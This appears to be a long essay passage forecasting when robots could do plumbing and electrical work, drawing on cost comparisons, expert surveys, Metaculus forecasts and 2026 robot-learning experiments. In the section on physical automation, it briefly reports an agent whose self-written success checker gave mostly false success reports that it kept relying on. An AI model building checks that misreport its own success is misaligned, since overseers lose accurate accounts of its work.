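To do the valve job for less than a plumber, the firm in this example would need all three changes: a shared operator, the plumber's damage rate and twice the speed. Together they bring the cost to about $99. A lower robot price would reduce the cost further, but it couldn't replace any of the three.

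The consulting firm Bain expects robots to do a wide range of physical tasks within five years at a cost that rivals or beats human labour, and includes construction among the industries that will adopt them. If that cost covers only the machine, a $20,000 robot working at a quarter of human speed is already cheaper than an American plumber, at $18 per hour of work compared with $42. The claim is also plausible for a warehouse, where the robot stays in one building and a dropped box costs little. But neither case shows that a robot could make money on repair calls.

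Work in new buildings is much more like warehouse work. The robot can stay on site for months, so nobody has to drive it to each job, and it can fit valves before anyone turns on the water. Without travel, damage or failed jobs, the plumber in the example costs $62 and the robot, with a shared operator, costs $63. A robot that was only slightly faster would be worth using there. It could also make up for some of its slowness by working through the night.

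The costs would be different if a family already owned a robot for laundry and tidying, and its maker sold valve replacement as an extra. The robot would already be paid for and in the house, so the extra costs would be the shared operator, the valve, failed jobs and damage. These add up to $90 even at the high damage rate, and $45 at the plumber's damage rate. The job would still cost $198 if the robot needed its own operator. A home robot good enough to do this could undercut plumbers on small jobs long before a robot that arrives in a van could, provided that the family, the maker or an insurer accepts the risk of a flood.

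## Expert surveys and published forecasts

Many people have published forecasts of when robots will do various tasks, but hardly any cover repairs. The closest is a 2023 estimate by AI researchers of when AI would be able to wire a new house.

### Wiring a new house

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each researcher estimated when AI could do four tasks from a list of 39. One task was to install the electrical wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence description, the information a human electrician would get, and no further help from people. About 250 researchers answered for each task. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do the wiring within 17 years, or by about 2040.

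"Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to, so wiring a house could count as feasible before any lab had done it or anyone sold the service. The home is also new, so the robot might never have to fish a cable through a finished wall. But wiring a whole house is a much bigger job than adding one socket, and a robot that could do it would probably have been able to add single sockets years earlier.

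The researchers expected six tasks to be more than ten years away. Wiring was the only physical one, and the other five were intellectual. The furthest away, at 27 years, was solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The researchers expected robots to be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee, or build any LEGO set from the instructions, before they could do wiring.

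The researchers expected house wiring to come about a decade before a solution of that kind, though no robot is known to have wired a house yet. That order depends on how hard they thought physical work is compared with mathematics. Rapid progress in mathematics is no reason to expect house wiring before 2040 if they underestimated the difficulty of physical work, but if they underestimated AI in general, 2040 is too late for wiring as well.

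The wiring question seems to have been new in 2023, and no later round of the survey appears to have been published, so its answers can't be compared with those from another year. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average.

### How the wording changes the answer

Half of the researchers gave the year by which a task would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible in a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Both methods were meant to measure the same belief, but they produced very different dates. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first method gave a 50% chance within 17 years and the second gave a 50% chance within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally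 and got 24 years. If the answers about wiring also differed by a factor of two, the combined 17-year estimate for wiring would be a blend of roughly 12 and 24 years, or 2035 and 2047.

The gap between the survey's forecasts for tasks and occupations was even larger. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. Both forecasts include plumbing. The two dates should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks, but they are 69 years apart.

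Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Or people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". If so, many of the researchers whose answers produced the 2047 date weren't considering work such as plumbing.

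The researchers who answered about occupations also each named one they expected to be among the last automated. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. Construction and repair weren't in the top five. These AI researchers evidently didn't share the common belief that the trades are the safest from automation, though they may have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate.

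### A scenario with a plumbing robot in it

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). For the first round, in summer 2025, it wrote three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional help. In the moderate one, they can do this in any American home, as fast and reliably as most people. In the rapid one, they can work in any home in the world and also fix plumbing problems that come up while they wash the dishes, without human guidance.

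That last robot would probably qualify as an unattended service, at least for the kitchen sink. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, put the average expert's chance of the rapid scenario at 23%. A reader objected in the comments that the panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. An expert who was certain of the moderate scenario, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid one, would have answered 25% for the rapid one.

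The institute and several economists later asked other groups for probabilities. The average for the rapid scenario was 16% among AI experts, 14% among economists and 13% among superforecasters. That scenario includes AI that writes prize-winning novels and does years of research in weeks, as well as a robot that can fix a sink, so these figures aren't probabilities for the robot alone. Someone who expects the novels but not the plumbing has to decide which scenario is closer overall.

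The panel's best-known forecast excludes the trades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives artificial general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The definition covers only non-physical tasks in mostly non-physical occupations, so an AI system could meet it without being able to do manual work.

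The forecasts behind these medians are also very uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, so much of the range would remain even if the experts all agreed.

### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website that collects people's probability forecasts and scores them once the outcome is known. Its question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot …* asks whether a robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave this a 74% chance. Many robots already sell for less than that, so the uncertainty is mostly about what counts as general-purpose and as learning from video. The site lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that raise the probability.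 A robot that learned to stack cups from a video might meet the criteria even if it couldn't do any plumbing work.

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is more informative because its questions are about employment, which official statistics measure. On 5 December 2026, its median forecast was that the United States would have 2.5% more construction workers in 2030 than in 2025, and 0.7% fewer in 2035 than in 2025. The middle half of the forecast for 2035 ran from a fall of 16.3% to a rise of 11.6%.

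A rough calculation converts these figures into a share of the work done by robots. If the amount of construction grows by a fraction *g*, and robots do a share *r* of it, employment changes by

$$(1+g)(1-r) - 1$$

If construction grows by 10% by 2035, the median employment forecast implies that robots will do about 10% of the work, and the lower end of the middle range implies about 24%. For robots to do half, employment would have to fall by 45%, or construction would have to double. These shares are probably too high, because prefabrication and better software also reduce the number of workers needed. The 48 forecasters therefore seem to think robots are unlikely to do most American construction work by 2035.

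Metaculus forecasters expect construction employment to do slightly better than overall employment, for which their median forecast is a 2.2% fall by 2035. That median was a fall of about 3% when Metaculus launched its forecasting hub. For software developers, the median forecast is a 10.4% fall.

In Metaculus' *Construction Workers*, professional forecaster Nathan Metzger sees a good chance that robots will be able to do all of these jobs by 2035. Yann Riviere, also a professional forecaster, expects chatbots to have only a marginal effect, by helping some people do repairs they would otherwise have called an electrician or plumber for, and thinks robotics is what matters. Metzger's view is compatible with the employment forecast, because robots could be able to do a job in 2035 but still do very little of it.

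The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections are also an implicit forecast. The bureau expects employment to grow 9% for electricians and 4% for plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters between 2024 and 2034, compared with about 3% for all occupations. Singulariki's *Construction Trades Workers* gives a figure of 5.6% for construction trades as a group. The bureau bases its projections largely on past trends, so they would miss a sudden change in what robots can do and are not a considered judgment that robots will fail.

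### Levine, Brooks and Hinton

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave one of the earliest dates. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median estimate of about 2030 for robots that can run a household on their own. He expects robots to become useful at a few jobs first and then improve quickly, because each robot at work produces more training data. He also thinks robots are easier to develop than self-driving cars, since they can often correct a mistake and learn from it, and modern AI models give them some common sense about situations they haven't encountered.

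Levine was talking about housework, and his argument is weaker for repairs, where some mistakes cause damage such as flooding. He also has an interest in people believing him, although his company has published more of its failures than most.

Rodney Brooks has been making predictions with dates attached since January 2018, and he scores them every New Year's Day. In the first list, he wrote that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030 and that he hoped they would be by 2040. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he added more predictions, including that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain pathetic compared with human hands beyond 2036.

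In 2018 he predicted that no robot would be able to get around almost any American home before 2026, even as a laboratory demonstration, and that an expensive product would not arrive before 2030. Figure's robots walked around 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. That isn't quite "almost any home", but it suggests that his earliest date was close, despite his reputation for pessimism.

Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than ordinary ones because they fail only if the technology comes early. A forecaster who gave 2100 as the earliest date for everything would have a nearly perfect record so far. Brooks's scorecard is still valuable because its dates are soon enough that they could plausibly prove wrong, and because it includes a section on what he nearly got wrong. Few robot companies have published a similar review of their own predictions.

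Brooks also argues that making a system work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. If so, a robot plumbing service that succeeds in one city could still be many years away from doing most of a country's plumbing.

In a podcast interview in June 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that AI would take a long time to match people at physical manipulation, so training as a plumber was a good bet. He didn't give a date. His advice could be good even if robots take over plumbing in 2045, provided that AI takes over most office jobs earlier. However, an 18-year-old who starts an apprenticeship now will still be working in the 2060s, and robots may be able to do the work before then.

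Hinton's earlier career advice is a reason for some caution. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. AI became very good at reading scans, but that is only part of the job. He could be making the opposite mistake with plumbers and underestimating automation, if robots become dexterous sooner than he expects.

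### The consultants

McKinsey has suggested that large-scale use of humanoid robots in construction is perhaps a decade away. Bain's five-year forecast covers physical tasks in many industries, not just construction, so both forecasts could be right.

Both firms also sell advice to companies that are deciding what to do about robots. A client is more likely to pay for a robot strategy if it thinks robots are five to ten years away than if it thinks they are 30 years away. The firms' forecasts could still be right, but they should count for less than forecasts from people who would lose reputation or money by being wrong.

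### How robotics forecasts have turned out

The target dates of some old forecasts have now arrived. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes answers that AI researchers gave in 2016 about assembling IKEA furniture. The median answers from 25 researchers were a 50% chance within five years and a 90% chance within ten, or by 2026. The middle half of the ten-year answers ranged from 50% to 99%.

They were right if assembling one chair is enough, because the robot in Singapore did that in 2018. But nobody has reported a robot assembling furniture that it hasn't trained on, using the real screws, and Epoch AI placed that task on the lowest of its five steps in 2026. By that stricter standard, 90% looks overconfident, though even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be wrong on one in ten predictions made at that level.

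Forecasts about software, by contrast, have tended to underestimate progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, whose median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The 2040 date for wiring is hard to correct for past errors, because adjusting for the error in the furniture forecast would move it later, while adjusting for the error in the software forecast would move it earlier.

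According to The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023), AI experts estimated that robots could do 39% of the work in 17 household tasks by 2033. This forecast can't be scored yet, and the average is difficult to score because "39% of domestic tasks" could mean that a robot does a few chores completely or part of each one.

No published survey seems to have compared forecasts of trade work by robotics specialists, who might be expected to know more, with those by other AI researchers. Grace and colleagues used AI and machine learning venues, none of which was a robotics conference. Researchers in industry were also only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, so the survey probably underrepresents those building commercial robots. The roboticists who have published dates disagree. Levine and Brooks have both spent their careers on robots,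 and their forecasts are among the furthest apart.

### The forecasts by milestone

None of these forecasters used the same four categories, so the milestone column below gives the closest match. Brooks's date is for robot hands, which matter for most trade work.

| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Closest milestone | Year or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues (AI researchers) | 2023 | A top lab could build AI that wires a new home | Demonstration | 50% by 2040 |
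| Zimmerman | 2026 | Humanoids widely used in construction | Supervised job | About 2031 |
| Levine | 2025 | Robots run a household on their own | Unattended service, for housework | About 2030 |
| Bain | 2025–26 | Robots do many physical tasks at a competitive cost | Unattended service, if repairs are included | About 2030–31 |
| AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 2025–26 | Rapid AI progress, including robots that fix kitchen plumbing | Unattended service | 16% by the end of 2030 |
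| Brooks | January 2026 | Robot hands in real use are still far worse than human ones | Unattended service | Beyond 2036 |
| Metzger | 2026 | Robots are able to do all construction jobs | Ability to do a majority of jobs | "Good chance" by 2035 |
| McKinsey | 2025–26 | Large-scale use of humanoids in construction | Part of the way to a majority of jobs | About 2035 |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | Change in US construction employment from 2025 to 2035 | Majority of jobs, by implication | Median fall of 0.7% |
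| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2025 | Growth in employment from 2024 to 2034 | Majority of jobs, by implication | Electricians 9%, plumbers 4% |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts predict different things. Levine's 2030 is for housework and the AI researchers' 2040 is for wiring a whole house, so a person could believe both. The dates for construction are also reasonably consistent, since humanoids could be common on building sites by 2035 and still do only a tenth of the work. Nobody in the table predicts that robots will do most of a trade's jobs before 2035, although Metzger thinks they might be able to.

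Forecasters disagree most about unattended service in the 2030s, mainly because they disagree about robots' dexterity. If Brooks is right, robots in 2036 will still be too clumsy for most of what a plumber does under a sink, and a service could exist only where better fittings or special tools compensate. If Levine is right about housework, robots will by then have been dexterous enough for cooking and laundry for about six years, and some company will probably have tried using them to repair a leaking sink trap. The two views differ by at least five years and could easily differ by fifteen.

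There are hardly any forecasts for the supervised job, although it is likely to be the first milestone that customers would notice. The only one in the table is Zimmerman's, which covers building sites and doesn't mention a plumber in the house. Metaculus could fill this gap by asking when a customer will first pay for a valve replacement in which a robot does all the manipulation and a plumber only supervises. The question would be easy to judge, and the answer might be known within a few years.

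## Whether advanced AI will bring the date forward

Levine's and Brooks's forecasts could both turn out to be too pessimistic if AI takes over much of the research behind robots.

### From automated research to robot plumbers

The argument has four steps:

1. AI does a growing share of AI research, so AI improves faster.
2. The improved AI designs better robot models, simulators and hardware, and robots learn to do most manual work.
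3. Robots help build factories and more robots, so production grows much faster than it could with human workers alone.
4. Robots become so cheap and numerous that they spread to ordinary trades, including plumbing and wiring.

AI has already changed how AI research is done. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says this progress would feed on itself if doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubled their quality. The same chips could then do twice as much research, which would double the quality again, until something else ran out. Estimates from past research are uncertain, but there is a good chance the returns are this high. Even if each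 doubling of effort produced only 0.7 of a doubling in quality, one initial doubling would set off a series of smaller and smaller gains, for a total of about 3.3 doublings, or ten times the original effort.

Writing code is only part of research, though. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that agents working alone explore a narrow range of ideas, although its system found an optimisation method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven simulated control tasks.

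Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He thinks the main thing today's robots lack is a competent controller, since people with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, manage to farm and weld.

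This is a good argument against waiting for a perfect robot hand. But a person with a prosthetic hook can still feel the load in the rest of the arm, and often has a second hand. Tau's cleaning robots left taps dripping even though a person was probably controlling them, so a competent controller may not be enough.

### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, calls the third step an industrial explosion. In January 2025, Todd made a rough estimate of its speed in *How quickly could robots scale up?* The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing 1,500 kilograms. If car factories switched to 80-kilogram robots and produced half as much by weight, they would make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years. If car factories couldn't switch, and production doubled every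 year from 10,000, it would take 17 years.

Todd guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make the growth 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. A reader of Todd's original post objected that robots need much more precise parts than cars do, and that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

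In AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, a superintelligent AI directs the construction of factories in special economic zones in 2028. By the end of that year, the factories make a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year. The scenario supports that figure partly by comparison with car plants, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is loose, since a tonne of cars is much easier to make than a tonne of machine tools.

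Binder uses better data, from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that if robots did all the work using 2017 methods, and nearly all output went into further growth, output would double about once a year. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the result. In an interview for Forethought, *How fast is post AGI growth*, he defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. His calculation assumes robots that can already do all the work, so it can't be used to predict when they will be able to.

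Small differences in doubling time have a large effect on the date. If production starts at *N*₀ a year and doubles every *d* years, the time it takes to reach *N* a year is

$$t = d \log_2\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)$$

Companies shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about 64,000. Shipments would have to double 7.55 times to reach a million a month, or 12 million a year.

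| Doubling time | Basis | Date of a million humanoids a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Growth in humanoid production from 2022 to 2025 | Mid-2030 |
| 12 months | Todd's slower case | Early 2034 |
| 20 months | Binder's economy with half its output consumed | Early 2039 |

Production would have to double every 3.7 months to reach that level by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* includes other kinds of robot in its million, so its forecast doesn't require humanoid production to grow quite that fast. Binder also expects robot production to grow faster than the economy at first, reaching tens of millions within a few years of AI that can do all human cognitive work.

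The six-month figure comes from Denain and Rivière's 2026 report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They don't trust it as a trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They also found that in wars and other emergencies, the yearly growth factor for goods such as tanks and drones typically became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. They think that if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. New factories would take at best six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. These estimates leave out any help from superintelligence or from robots that build robots.

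Even 1.5 million robots a year would be plenty for plumbing. The United States has roughly half a million plumbers and pipefitters. If each robot worked at a quarter of a plumber's speed for twice as many hours, a million robots could replace them all. Supply is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, unless other buyers outbid plumbing firms.

In an industrial explosion, robots would probably go to factories before they took on repair work. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. A repair robot would take longer because it would spend much of its day in a van or waiting for a call. Binder also thinks that more people might work in factories during the boom. Those factories would need wiring, so the early years could be very good for human electricians.

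### AI agents that run robot experiments

In 2026, several groups produced direct evidence about the second step by letting AI agents write a program for a robot, run it, study what went wrong and revise it.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to eight two-armed robots. (Ken Goldberg, who described the 100,000-year data gap, is a co-author.) People helped to set up each task, partly by recording a few minutes of successes and failures so that the agents could write software to tell them apart. The agents then chose training methods, ran trials and copied each other's best ideas without human help.

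With eight robots instead of one, learning to push a T-shaped block into position took two hours instead of about five, and learning to insert pins into holes took about 40 minutes instead of more than an hour and a half. These gains came from adding robots. Nobody seems to have measured well how much replacing human researchers would help, though Xiao and colleagues report that the agents mastered the pin task faster than a leading method that kept people involved.

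The gains also shrink as the fleet grows. If the part of the block work that extra robots can't speed up always takes the same time, that time is about 1.6 hours, and even an unlimited fleet would learn only about three times as fast as one robot.

The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as cutting a zip tie, but the robot could retry up to eight times. With that many retries, a robot that succeeded on only 40% of independent attempts would also reach 99%. Retrying is less acceptable when the task is cutting a water pipe.

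*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills learned this way hold up in new scenes. Agents practised five tasks, such as stacking blocks and standing a cup upright, on a real two-armed robot for up to 12 hours each. A person then set up scenes the agents hadn't seen. The best agent's program scored 70%, with half marks for partial successes, and the other two agents' programs scored 41% and 36%. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot live instead of writing a program beforehand, its score rose from 41% to 88%, but a typical attempt took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for the finished programs.

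Better general AI made better robots, which is the most important result for the argument. In simulation, the language models' ranking on robot tasks mostly matched their ranking on an index of general ability. Two models one point apart on the index were 15 percentage points apart on the hardest tasks. A company that improves its language model for other reasons may therefore improve robots too.

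General models can also help robots work in unfamiliar places. In *WetRobo* (2026), a coding agent handled a cap successfully in two laboratories, while a VLA trained in the first laboratory failed in the second. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed a general-purpose model a translucent image of the robot in its planned position, so that the model could correct the plan before the arm moved. The system succeeded in 75.6% of trials on a simulated benchmark. Checking a plan this way would be useful before drilling into a wall, as long as the robot knew where the pipes were.

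### Why physical work is slow to automate

A robot has to wait for things to happen in the real world, and simulation can only partly replace physical trials. All three agents that Xiao and colleagues tested solved the block task in simulation, but two failed with real robots, where friction and contact vary between trials. AI might build better simulators, but Wang and colleagues found it hard to make an accurate simulated copy of a robot hand. They didn't always need one, since an agent using the real hand learned to type on a number pad at more than five keys a second within two and a half hours.

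Practice also wears out hardware, and the gripper pads in the experiments wore through. A bigger problem was that the agents reset their own practice scenes and rarely made them difficult. Six practice runs each ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes. A robot plumber that practised on valves it had fitted itself would have the same problem, because it would never practise on a corroded one.

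Agents can also be wrong about whether they have succeeded. In a simulated experiment, one agent wrote its own success checker after only 16 trials. The checker reported success on 699 later attempts, and 91% of those reports were false. The agent had saved the checker's result as a fact, which misled it in every later session.

AI will probably help robots learn some trade skills much faster than others. Electrical tests give a number within seconds, so an agent could practise wiring with reliable feedback. A plumbing joint, however, can hold for months before it leaks. A company with a hundred robots, each doing five jobs a day, would need only six days to complete the 3,000 flood-free jobs needed to show a low accident rate. But if bad joints take six months to fail, the company has to wait six months to find out whether those jobs were flood-free, however many robots it has.

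### Why rules and habits could be slower

Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

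They don't treat these delays as fixed, and ask whether drug testing could be faster. The same question applies to repairs. A state could approve a robot model after a standard set of test jobs, instead of requiring a licensed plumber to take responsibility for each job.

Binder replies that a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks bans won't last, because robot factories would move to places that allowed them and make those places rich. The argument about bans is persuasive for factories but much weaker for repairs, because a leaking valve in Boston has to be fixed under Boston's rules.

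His answer to the problem of leftover tasks has a similar weakness. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That works if the worker can walk from one machine to the next. But if a robot does 95% of an hour-long valve job and a plumber has to drive for half an hour to do the remaining three minutes, the plumber's time per job falls only from 90 minutes to 33, so each plumber can do 2.7 times as many jobs. Controlling the robot remotely would save the drive, if the robot's hands were good enough for the part it got stuck on.

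### An unskilled person with an AI in their ear

AI could change the trades before robots do, by telling an unskilled person how to make a repair. The person would point a phone or a head-mounted camera at a faulty valve, for example, and hear instructions through an earpiece. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI does something similar on a huge scale, using smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to direct people building factories.

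The idea is attractive because it needs no robot hand. The AI would identify the type of valve and explain which way to turn the nut, while the person would supply the dexterity and sense of touch. The AI couldn't feel whether the nut was snug, but the person could tell it. Teaching someone to recognise a stuck main valve by feel would be harder, and the AI would also have to tell them when to stop and call a plumber.

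There seems to be no published trial of untrained people doing plumbing or wiring repairs with an AI's guidance. Researchers could run a useful one cheaply by giving 200 people a leaking valve to fix on a test rig, letting half use an AI guide and half use ordinary videos, and counting the leaks a month later.

Householders have the most to gain. At the prices used earlier for the valve job, they would save $150 by doing it themselves. If a flood costs $5,000, they would save money on average, ignoring their own time, as long as they caused one in fewer than 3% of jobs, which is 30 times the rate assumed for plumbers. A firm would save less, because a guided helper who cost $25 an hour and took an hour and a half would cost $37.50, not much below the plumber's $42. But the firm could hire helpers when it couldn't find plumbers.

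Guided repair could either delay robots or bring them forward. It would take away some of the easy jobs that a robot might do first, leaving plumbers with the harder ones. But it would also produce recordings of repairs in real homes, including step-by-step instructions and mistakes, which is the data that robot companies lack.

### Which steps have evidence

The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is strong for writing code and weaker for open-ended research. The 2026 robot experiments show that AI agents can write working control programs and run training on real machines, and that better language models do this better. But these experiments cover short tasks that people chose, and none shows an AI agent designing a more durable robot hand or learning a plumbing repair.

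The case for explosive growth through robots building robots rests on calculations and historical comparisons. Industrial arms already help make other robots, but no robot economy has doubled without human labour. No direct evidence shows that such a boom would quickly reach home repairs. Repair by unskilled people guided by AI could arrive sooner, but it is still untested.
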